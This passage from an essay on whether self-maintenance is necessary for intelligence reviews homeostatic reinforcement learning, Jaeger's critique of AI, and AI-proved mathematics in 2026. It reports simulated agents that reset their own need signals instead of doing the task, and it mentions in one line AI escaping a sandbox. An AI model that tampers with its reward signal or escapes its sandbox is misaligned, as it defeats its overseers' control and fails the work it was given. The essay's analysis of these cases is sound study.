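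Kiverstein and colleagues also consider the objection that an accurate model of an autonomous agent need not itself be an autonomous agent. The simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, and it would not fall apart if it stopped. Froese and Taguchi had argued in 2019 that nothing can affect an agent's behaviour by mattering to it in a fully deterministic simulation, so an agent with real concerns needs some indeterminacy. Indeterminacy alone can't be enough, because an engineer could supply it by adding random noise. The distinction between a model and a real instance is important for deciding whether anything matters to an agent, but much less important for judging its competence, because a program that models a chess player well enough also plays chess.

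## 2014 to 2026: machines rewarded for regulating internal variables

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to favour those that bring it the most reward over time. The reward is a number, and in most artificial agents a programmer decides which outcomes earn it. Reinforcement learning is therefore a way to pursue a goal, and it leaves open where the goal comes from. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed that, for animals, an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body's internal variables closer to their set points.

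Other researchers have since used this definition to motivate artificial agents. Enactivists would object, as they did to Parisi's thirsty robot, that such a signal gives a machine no motive of its own. The experiments can still show whether regulating internal variables makes a machine more capable, which is the part of claim (1) about competence.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin adapted the idea of drive from the psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. They define drive as the distance between the internal variables and their set points:

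D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here H is the list of internal variables, hᵢ is the current value of one of them and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with deviation. If both are 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. An outcome that changes the internal state by K brings a homeostatic reward equal to the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

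Suppose an animal has one variable for food and one for water, each with a set point of 10. At (6, 7) it is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water, so its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A meal adds 4 units of food, and a drink adds 3 units of water.

| State before (food, water) | Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | Meal | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (6, 7) | Drink | 5 | 4 | 1 |
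| (6, 10) | Meal | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (10, 10) | Meal | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is a reward for a hungry animal and a punishment for a full one. It is also worth less to a hungry animal that is also thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin point out that needs compete in this way, since hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Drive gives a graded measure of how well the animal is doing, which Di Paolo found missing from the norm of autopoiesis. But the formula has no term for death. A drive of 5 might mean mild discomfort or imminent death, depending on where the edge of the viability set lies.

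### When seeking reward keeps the body stable

The paper's main mathematical result connects this reward to homeostasis. If the animal at (6, 7) has the meal and then the drink, it gets rewards of 2 and 3. If it has the drink first, it gets 1 and 4. The total is 5 either way, because each reward is the difference between two successive drives and the intermediate drives cancel out. The total would also be 5 if the animal starved itself down to (0, 0) before recovering, so an animal maximizing the plain sum has no reason to avoid the dangerous route.

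Keramati and Gutkin therefore require discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the second reward counts for nine tenths of its value. Eating first is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and drinking first 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Eating first also leaves the animal closer to its set points in the meantime, with a drive of 3 instead of 4. For any path that ends at the set point,

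discounted reward = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

where H₀ is the starting state. In the example, 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.7 and 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6. The starting drive is the same for every path, and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the most reward is also the path with the least deviation.

The result holds only if the discount factor is below 1, and the proof compares only paths that start from the same state and finish at the set point. The animal must also judge correctly, on average, how much an outcome will change its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that saccharin is attractive because its taste leads animals to overestimate its value to the body.

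The proof holds even if a set point is lethal, so seeking reward amounts to self-maintenance only if the set points are compatible with survival. Keramati and Gutkin attribute animals' set points to evolution, which they think also determines m and n.

### What the theory explains in animals

A simple feedback controller reacts to a deviation after it occurs, whereas animals often act beforehand. In one experiment, rats were given a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same, because warming up at the cue reduces the total deviation over the day.

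The theory also explains why thirsty animals in another experiment kept pecking a key that delivered water to the mouth but never made a habit of pecking one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. In the model, animals estimate the benefit of water from its taste and feel, so water that bypasses the mouth produces no reward. That water still reduces thirst, and the animals in the experiment stopped once they had received enough by either route.

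When n > m > 1, the model also avoids risk. For a single variable with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the deficit. An animal 4 units short gets a reward of 16 − 4 = 12 from a guaranteed 2 units of food. A gamble with an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives the same average amount of food, but its average reward is only 8.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin had to add a non-homeostatic reward, a fixed bonus, T, for very tasty food on top of the reward for the fall in drive. They showed that with a squared drive and portions of size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With portions of 2 units and a bonus of 8, an animal with a set point of 10 would eat as if its set point were 12. A term unrelated to the body's needs can therefore change the level at which an agent holds its body, which is further evidence against claim (3), that designers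 cannot choose what such a system regulates.

Keramati and Gutkin don't claim that all goals come from bodily stability. They note that survival may itself be a means to reproduction and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. Their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable, and they left social rewards and the appeal of novelty for later work. The theory therefore supports claim (2), that self-maintenance fixes what a system ultimately wants, less strongly than the paper's title might suggest.

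They also asked how an animal can learn to avoid states that would kill it the first time it entered them. Their simulated agents began 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit up or down at each step. Each step away from the set point was punished, so agents usually turned back before going far. Among 100,000 agents, none strayed more than 61 units in 1,500 steps. The simulation had no lethal limit, so all of them survived, as they would have with a limit of 100 units. At least one would have died while learning if the limit had been 50.

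### Movement as a by-product of need

Early models of this kind were small. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) tried to extend them to rich sensory input and continuous control of movement with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks. This work began with the "neural homeostat" that Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) described in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*. A neural homeostat is a simulated agent with a body. It stabilises its internal state by interacting with its surroundings, and its only reward comes from the state of its body.

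In a comparison of several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies, the fall in drive performed best. A longer article, *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, followed in *Neural Networks* in 2024. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain its main finding in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Coordinated movement of the whole body appeared as a side effect of regulating the internal state, because a hungry agent cannot restore its energy from within and has to get to food. The 2024 agents controlled their movements continuously, and some did so from camera-like images combined with other senses.

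This shows that a designer does not need to reward walking or steering separately. It is less clear that homeostasis in particular is the reason. A program rewarded only for winning at Go also develops elaborate skills, because they help it win. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues described the complexity of the reward as "outsourced" to the interaction of body and environment, but this could happen with any simple goal that is hard to reach.

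More distinctively, homeostasis has no end point, unlike a game of Go, because a body uses energy for as long as it works. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* draws on theoretical biology to consider homeostasis as a possible open-ended objective for autonomous agents. Having several needs at once also produces behaviour that looks odd in the short term. In Yoshida and colleagues' example, a body fighting an infection lets its temperature rise, which increases one deviation for a while in order to reduce the total over a longer period.

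In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues used simulations to test whether a single learner should handle all of an agent's competing needs. Dividing the agent into subagents, each responsible for one need, greatly improved its ability to keep all its variables in balance. This result doesn't fit easily with the idea that an agent's concern for itself has to come from one unified self, although the subagents shared a body.

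Yoshida and colleagues write that the framework lets agents learn without an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body. The agent does compute its reward internally, but in a simulation the programmer defines that reward by deciding that the agent has an energy level, how fast it falls and which value is best. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Yoshida has also recast the problem as maximising the probability of survival over many steps. Such an agent might not need set points, but someone would still have to define the conditions under which it dies.

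### An agent that could satisfy itself

An agent's total homeostatic reward can never exceed the drive it started with, because the intermediate drives cancel. Some researchers have hoped that this limit makes homeostatic reward safer than reward an agent can accumulate without limit. Metoyer (2026) tested the idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving* by giving agents a way to cheat.

The agents acted in small grid worlds. In one, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and they got a separate reward for succeeding. They also had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time, and relieving it brought a reward. Drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Some agents could also tamper with the signal through an extra action that reset all three needs to zero without doing anything in the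 world.

- In the key-and-door task, agents with the extra action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.
- In a second, similar task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.
- In one comparison, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, and those with needs they could reset succeeded in 1 of 20.
- When each use of the extra action cost 0.1, the agents solved the task in every run.

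Agents could earn more reward by solving the task than by giving up. An agent that never solved it could earn at most 0.75 in total, whereas on every layout Metoyer checked, it could have earned more than 1.4 by resetting its needs once or twice and then solving the task. The agents did not learn this and kept choosing their actions almost at random.

This is probably partly because frequent resets removed the rewards that would have guided the agents. An agent choosing at random among seven actions resets its needs about once every seven steps. At the slower of the two growth rates in the main comparison, a need reaches only about 0.04 in that time, so the reward for picking up the key would be about 0.002. If the need had never fallen from its starting level, the reward would have been at least 0.25.

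These agents regulated their internal variables well and were bad at almost everything else. An enactivist could fairly reply that their needs were not real, because nothing would have happened to an agent that ignored them, whereas an animal that could switch off its hunger would soon starve. But an enactivist who says this can no longer suggest that internal regulation is enough to produce competence. Internal regulation helped Metoyer's agents only when they had no easier way to satisfy their needs than doing things that were useful for the task.

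### A network whose guesses affect its learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and the Google researcher Hartmut Neven tried to give a network something closer to a real need. The network had to recognise handwritten digits, and the variable at stake was its learning rate, which controls how much it changes its connections after each example. The network adapts slowly if the rate is too low and overreacts to each example if it is too high.

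They ruled that the digits 0 to 4 lower the learning rate and that 5 to 9 raise it. The procedure worked as follows:

1. The network learned from a stream of labelled images, starting with a learning rate of 0.005.
2. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, it considered whether to "ingest" the current digit. If it took the digit for an 8, ingesting it would raise the rate by 0.0005.
3. It simulated a version of itself with the new rate and another with the old one, and tested both on the images it had seen most recently.
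4. It ingested the digit only if the version with the new rate was more accurate.

The researchers changed the environment by repeatedly picking two digits and swapping their labels, so that every image of a 0 might be labeled "nine" and every 9 "zero". They compared the homeostatic network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose learning rate drifted randomly, running each 20 times.

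When the labels stayed the same, the network with the constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate with up to about 10 label swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the constant network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic one kept improving. The homeostatic network also did best on average when periods of less and more frequent swapping alternated, although it raised its learning rate when swaps were frequent and hardly lowered it afterwards. The pattern was similar on a second set of images, which showed clothing.

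The experiment by Man and colleagues supports the conclusion that a network copes better with rapid change if it can adjust its learning rate. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that vulnerability can benefit a learner. They did not include a network that tested a higher and a lower rate at the same intervals and kept whichever worked better, but ingested no digits and so had nothing at stake. Such a network might have done just as well. They also did not compare their network with one trained using Adam, a widely used method that adapts the size of each change to a network's weights.

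The idea that the network is vulnerable to its own mistakes has another problem. In the published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it, not on which digit it is. If the network classifies a 3 as an 8, it evaluates a higher learning rate, and it gets that rate if it ingests the digit. The error changes which option the network evaluates, but it can't poison the network the way mistaking one mushroom for another can kill an animal. The network also kept running whatever its learning rate was, so the experiment did not put its existence at risk.

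### Soft robots and shared fate

The network was a small step toward the self-preserving robots that Man and Damasio had proposed in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They hold that in organisms with minds, feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is doing and are critical for regulating behaviour. They proposed that a machine with something like homeostasis might acquire an equivalent of feeling and use it to evaluate its own actions. They expected such machines to work better across a range of environments and to be useful for studying consciousness.

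The softness matters because a soft skin stretches and tears gradually, and can produce a signal at each stage, whereas a rigid metal arm often works normally until it breaks. The research Man and Damasio drew on includes electronic skins that detect and locate damage, and self-healing materials. They combined this with multisensory abstraction, in which a network merges several senses into more general representations, so that a robot could connect the state of its body with what it sees and hears.

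In a simulation, the programmer decides what limits a robot's body has. In a physical soft robot, the material sets some of them. For example, a silicone skin might tear when stretched to twice its length. But the engineer chose silicone, and a skin that can tear gives the robot only a viability set, the range of states in which it stays intact. For the robot to tend to stay in that range, someone still has to connect its sensors to whatever guides its behaviour.

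Man and colleagues acknowledged in *Need is All You Need* that building robots to preserve themselves has obvious risks. The 2019 proposal was to give such machines more feelings, so that they could also understand the self-interest of others. Yoshida and Man (2024) explored this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, using pairs of simulated agents, each responsible for its own well-being. One way of linking them was to let an agent observe its partner's internal state, and another was to couple the two states.

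Homeostatic reward is the reduction in an agent's drive, so whether an agent shares a partner's hunger or merely knows about it could affect whether it helps. Suppose that feeding a hungry partner raises the agent's own drive by 0.5 and lowers the partner's by 4. If the agent merely knows about the hunger, its reward for helping is −0.5. If half of the partner's drive is added to its own, the reward is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The agent will then feed its partner even though it acts only to regulate itself, because a designer has made the partner's hunger part of what it regulates.

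For Sims, regulating a variable isn't enough. He mentions homeostatic reinforcement learning among the approaches that put homeostasis at the centre of behaviour, but thinks that AI research has not directly addressed self-concern. Sims describes three features as necessary, though not sufficient, for self-concern in living things:

- **Controlled exchange of energy.** The system actively obtains resources and directs how it uses them to rebuild and maintain itself. A cell does this through metabolism.
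- **Body parts that inform about both inside and outside.** The parts in contact with the surroundings carry information about the world and about the system's own state at the same time. Skin on a hot pan registers both the heat of the pan and the danger to itself.
- **Shared fate of parts.** The system consists of parts within parts, which support one another over different timescales. Liver cells die if the heart stops, and the heart fails if too many liver cells die.

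Engineers could probably meet the second condition with existing sensors, and a damage-detecting skin comes close. The first condition requires a machine that makes its own parts, and neither Yoshida's simulated agents nor the digit-reading network does this.

The third condition conflicts with good engineering practice. Designers usually try to stop one failure from causing others, and they prefer parts that can be replaced separately. They could build a robot whose motors and processor decayed whenever its battery ran flat, but it would be worse at most jobs. Unless shared fate improved the robot's behaviour, meeting the condition would make it more like an organism without making it more intelligent. Sims derives the three features from living things, so the list alone cannot show that every intelligent system needs them.

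### Drives that engineers write down

Other researchers have let engineers supply the drives. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed an agent that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. The core of the design is an intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's discomfort at a given moment. This discomfort can be pain or hunger, but the engineer can also include drives for a robot to stand up or interact with people.

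The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so the agent cannot change it by learning. LeCun intended this to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction. A second component, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the agent can avoid a situation that is comfortable now but will lead to discomfort later. "Intrinsic" here refers to the cost's location in the agent and has little to do with Nicholson's intrinsic purpose. Self-maintenance is optional in this architecture, since an engineer could leave out hunger and keep the drive to interact with people.

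Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives internal regulation a more central place. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state, as when a person notices hunger or a racing heart. For a machine, the internal variables might include its energy supply, the strain on its motors, its temperature and its uncertainty. Each has a preferred range, and leaving the range has a cost. The reward combines this with the task:

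reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

λ determines how much internal regulation matters compared with the task. Suppose a robot would earn a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, but the trip would overheat its motor, for a homeostatic penalty of 4. With λ = 1, the delivery is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot goes ahead. With λ = 3, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot lets the motor cool instead.

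Candia-Rivera suggests that this formula may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability, but subtracting a penalty doesn't guarantee that. If the parcel were urgent and worth 20, the robot with λ = 3 would still gain 8 by overheating its motor. The penalty rules this out only if it grows fast enough to outweigh the reward for any task.

Another part of the framework is better suited to protecting the machine. It scores each action for keeping the machine stable, for avoiding predicted trouble and for exploring, then adds the three scores using weights that sum to 1 and change with circumstances. If the weight on stability rises to 1 near the edge of the viability set, only stability determines what the machine does. When conditions are safe, the weight shifts to exploration. Whether stability comes first depends on the rule that adjusts the weights, which a designer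 has to write or train.

The framework is a proposal based on a review of research, so its benefits are untested. Candia-Rivera writes that artificial systems "do not possess existential concern" and does not claim that the framework would make a machine care. In the framework, words such as "meaning" describe only how internal variables guide the machine's behaviour.

### Who made the choices

| System | Variables | Set points or preferred levels | Relative weights |
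|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, according to Keramati and Gutkin | Evolution | Evolution | Evolution, through n and m |
| Yoshida and colleagues' simulated agents | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, in the drive formula |
| Metoyer's grid-world agents | Metoyer | Metoyer, at zero for every need | Metoyer, equal for the three needs |
| The network in *Need is All You Need* | Researchers | None fixed; the network finds a level that suits the data | None, as there is one variable |
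| LeCun's architecture | Engineer | Engineer, in the hard-wired cost | A module that adjusts them to the situation |
| Candia-Rivera's framework | Designer | Designer, as preferred ranges | Designer, partly through a rule that changes them |

The digit-reading network is the only one of these machines that was not given a target value for the variable it regulated. Its learning rate settled at different values depending on how often the labels changed. But the researchers still chose the standard for a good value, which was accuracy on the labels they supplied. When they swapped two labels, the network learned the new ones, so its self-regulation made it better at following whatever they currently counted as correct.

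## 2023 to 2026: can there be intelligence without self-maintenance?

The machines in these experiments regulated some internal variable, even if a researcher had chosen it. Large language models, which account for much of the recent progress in AI, have no variable they must keep within bounds to go on working. Training adjusts a network until it predicts text well, and further training rewards it for good answers. People pay for the electricity and replace broken chips. If genuine intelligence requires self-maintenance (claim 1), there should be some limit to how intelligent these models can become.

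In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the philosopher of biology Johannes Jaeger argued that there is such a limit and that more computing power and training data will not remove it.

### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger counts at least seven abilities as part of general intelligence. He thinks researchers can formalise three of them: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks AI deals only with the first three because of differences between organisms and algorithms.

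One difference is that organisms produce themselves. A cell's primary goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when the task is as general as completing phrases. Jaeger therefore regards programs as their users' tools and thinks the term "AI agent" is a mistake.

Organisms also have no separation between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, the genome specifies the enzymes that read it. A newly made protein must then fold into its working shape, and the folding depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and no gene specifies.

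Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a large world. In a small world, every problem has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of possible steps between them. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. This threatens an infinite regress, because the organism has to know what is relevant to limit its search, but finding out what is relevant is itself a search that needs limits. Jaeger thinks organisms escape the regress because staying alive makes some things matter to them.

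He concludes that true artificial general intelligence is "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework, and that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory. He accepts that algorithms may outperform people at particular tasks.

Jaeger's argument about large worlds adds little independent support to his case, because it depends on the first difference. He says that even a bacterium can tell what is relevant, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. Natural selection produced those mechanisms over many generations, and the bacterium inherited them. Training might give a network such mechanisms in much the same way. Jaeger needs a reason to credit the bacterium with this ability but not the network, and the reason he offers is that the bacterium produces itself.

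### What AI proved in 2026

Jaeger listed intricate proofs with many steps among the tasks at which algorithms beat people, so a long proof by a machine would not surprise him. But he also denied that algorithms can "conceive" or "create", and the AI mathematics of 2026 tests that claim.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as Max Cut, where the aim is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees a result within about 12 per cent of the best division. The conjecture implies that, for Max Cut and many similar problems, guaranteeing even a slightly better result is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

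In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the first reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written and said it introduces "a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding possible solutions that differs from the two well-known codes she compared it with. The paper comes with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

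A second result concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. For matrices with n rows, the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that by 2024 researchers had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.371, and that many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4. For very large matrices, doubling n therefore multiplies the work of the best methods by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method.

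The hard part was to show that no method can beat 9/4. According to Maier, the proof supposes that one can, and uses it to compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Compressing such networks repeatedly would make them smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the method cannot exist. The proof thus turned a question about multiplying tables into one about comparing words, which looks very much like finding a new way to represent a problem.

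*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post, reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The title is a joke about a phrase from 2021, "stochastic parrots", which critics used for language models because they supposedly string words together without reference to meaning. Jaeger placed his view "very firmly" at that end of the debate.

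Within a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes this as without precedent in the history of science. Most of the 372 October results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which can sometimes be easier to find (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

None of the models behind these proofs has a metabolism or would fall apart if it stopped running. People maintain their computers, but claim (1) is about systems that maintain themselves. The results bear very differently on the various things that self-maintenance might be necessary for:

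| Self-maintenance is necessary for | After the AI mathematics of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and solving stated problems | False |
| Finding new representations | Very hard to defend |
| Working out what the problem is | Mostly untested |
| Having goals of one's own | Untouched |
| Consciousness | Untouched |

A human mathematician's new construction, once written down, can be described as only a new arrangement of symbols within a fixed formal language. Someone who still holds the second form of the claim could describe the new code and the word-testing networks the same way, but that gives no reason to treat them differently from the mathematician's construction.

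The third form does better because mathematics is close to a perfect small world. Its axioms and rules are fixed, and Aaronson described the mathematicians and computer scientists affected as those who cared about "crisply-stated problems". Deciding which question a struggling company or a sick patient faces is a different kind of task. Some evidence does come from outside mathematics. Jaeger thought it extremely unlikely that an autonomous general AI would run free outside its preconfigured computing environment. By September 2026, Aaronson was listing escape from a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs safely) among the things AI had done (*The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, 2026). An escape requires a program to notice possibilities that its operators overlooked, but it does not show that the program could cope with ambiguity in general.

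Leech and colleagues report that the October results came from about 4,000 major open problems that OpenAI had posed to its model. The model presumably chose many intermediate targets, but it pursued them to solve problems that somebody else had selected. Jaeger would expect this. So would anyone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since the same skill would have served a different list of problems equally well.

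### Is the intelligence borrowed?

A defender of claim (1) can accept all these proofs but attribute the intelligence in them to the people who built the models and wrote their training texts. Sims said something similar about the imaginary dog detector. Jaeger goes further and holds that the correlations a model finds are "fully precoded in the data", even if they are too complicated for people to notice.

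Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release, contains an example that seems to support the reply. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". The model had borrowed from him, but he had not seen that his trick would solve those problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

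If "derived" means that a model learned its methods from people, the models' intelligence is derived, but so is that of every mathematician who had a teacher. If it means that the answers already existed in what people had written, the reply is false for the most striking results. Many specialists expected the matrix exponent to be 2, so a system that repeated their views would have given the wrong answer. Aaronson mentions a problem in quantum computing, which he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, whose solution was also the opposite of what most researchers expected. The answers can still be called "precoded" because they follow logically from familiar axioms, but so can every theorem that people have proved.

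The published record leaves some doubt about particular proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders cannot tell how much direction the model got on the others. If a prompt contained the main idea, that would be a good reason to credit a person with the idea.

Two experiments could provide more direct evidence against the reply. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before a certain date and see whether it arrives at ideas that people had later. They could also give a model the axioms of a field without any human proofs and let it learn by setting itself exercises. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level in a similar way, from the rules and games against itself. If the same approach produced deep mathematics, the human contribution would shrink to the axioms, the learning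 procedure and the hardware.

A defender might then say that people still designed the learning procedure. But every artificial system has a designer somewhere in its history, so no performance could count against this version of the reply. The same reasoning would also imply that animals' intelligence is not their own, since natural selection shaped how they learn. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say what would change their minds and then find a reason not to change them. To avoid this, a defender has to state in advance which results would show that a machine's intelligence is its own.

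The reply makes more sense as a claim about who owns a goal. That may depend on where the goal came from, just as who owns a painting depends on its history and not on how it looks. But then the reply doesn't imply that a machine will fail at anything.

### Can an algorithm produce itself?

Jaeger has another argument, which would apply even to a machine that had learned nothing from people. It comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and concludes that no algorithm can completely capture a living system. In outline, it runs as follows:

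1. In a cell, the components that drive its processes, such as enzymes, are themselves products of those processes. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation.
2. A complete account of one component therefore refers to others, and the account of those refers back to the first.
3. An algorithm works through instructions that somebody has fixed beforehand.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot contain the circle, and any simulation of a cell leaves something out.

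Jaeger leaves the technical defence of this argument to other works. He also grants that programs can reproduce the dynamics of self-production, for example in systems whose operations rewrite their own rules.

The third step does not lead to the fourth as easily as it seems to, because a process with a circular description can still happen in sequence over time. Suppose that enzymes A and B each help to make the other. Every hour, half of each breaks down, and each gains half the amount of the other that was present at the start of the hour. If there are 8 units of A and 4 of B, an hour later there are 6 of each, and the amounts then stay the same. If each gains only four tenths of the other's amount, the total shrinks by a tenth every hour, from 12 to 10.8 to 9.72 and on towards zero. A very short program can calculate these amounts even though each enzyme depends on the other.

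Recent work on organisational closure similarly emphasises time. *A Matter of Time* argues that self-reference makes sense only as a process unfolding over time, because the parts of an organism act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds. The paper redescribes a self-producing system as a network of probabilities that change with its history and surroundings. This makes the circularity of self-production look like less of an obstacle to modelling a cell on a computer, though it does not prove that a computer could capture everything about one. The paper also denies that intrinsic purpose alone is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

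A more general version of the dispute concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could calculate whatever a person could calculate by following a definite procedure. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, note that nobody can prove the thesis, because "definite procedure" is partly an intuitive notion, but that every general model of computation so far has had the same power. They suspect that life and cognition may not fit entirely within these limits. But they point out that nobody has shown any physical process to be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could compute it. The existing proofs of undecidability concern mathematical models of physical systems and rely on infinities that may not exist in nature. So the claim that organisms do something no computer could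 calculate remains open.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue that a process can be computable without being a computation, a distinction that people in this dispute tend to miss. For example, a Watt governor uses spinning weights to regulate a steam engine. An engineer can calculate what the governor will do, even though the governor itself isn't calculating anything.

The converse error is to treat a calculation of a process as the process. The program for the two enzymes produces no enzymes. If someone pauses it, the numbers stay in memory, whereas real enzymes would go on breaking down. So simulated self-production is not self-production, at least not of anything in a cell. But a valid proof is still valid if a simulated mathematician produces it, and a good enough model of a chess player still plays chess. Even if Rosen was right that every simulation of an organism leaves something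 out, someone would still have to show that intelligence depends on the missing part. The 2026 results make it hard to believe that skill at mathematics depends on it.

Jaeger also compares something abstract with something physical. He observes that an algorithm does not use energy to persist and that people can store, erase and reload it, but the same is true of a genome sequence in a database. A living cell should be compared with a running computer, which does use energy. The computer cannot make its own chips, but this is because of how people build computers, rather than because of a limit on computation.

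### Seth on consciousness and life

Seth thinks consciousness may be more like metabolism than like proving a theorem. He defends biological naturalism, by which he means that only living things can be conscious, though some of them may not be. He mainly argues against the assumption that the right computations would be enough for consciousness, whatever carried them out.

Supporters of that assumption often ask us to imagine replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person would behave as before, and it seems odd to suppose that consciousness would fade unnoticed. Seth replies that such parts may be impossible to make. For example, brain cells signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through cell membranes, so silicon parts would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some of the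 electrical pulses by which brain cells communicate also help maintain the cells, by protecting them from damaging by-products of metabolism.

Seth says these considerations make the computational view less plausible without disproving it. They are most persuasive against the idea of an exact silicon copy of a human brain. But the models that proved theorems in 2026 are not copies of brains, so we can infer little about what they can do from the difficulty of copying a brain in silicon.

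He also cites research on how bacteria swim toward food as a sign of a link between metabolism and mind. The link is imperfect, since *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot metabolise.

Seth's argument is about consciousness, so even if he is right, it supports claim (1) only if intelligence requires consciousness. He allows that some forms of intelligence might require consciousness in practice, but if today's models are not conscious, the recent proofs show that research mathematics is not one of those forms.

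Seth doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, and he expects artificial consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. This raises the question of how closely a machine could resemble a living thing.

### A robot that orders its own spare parts

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, answers that engineers could build an autopoietic machine with fairly ordinary technology. He does not see why consciousness should need autopoiesis, but argues that such a requirement wouldn't exclude machines anyway. He imagines a robot with these features:

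- It runs on solar power and moves toward light when its charge is low.
- Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it runs out of power.
- When it detects a fault in a leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible, disconnects the old one and installs the replacement.
- It has three processors, so that it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a new one arrives.
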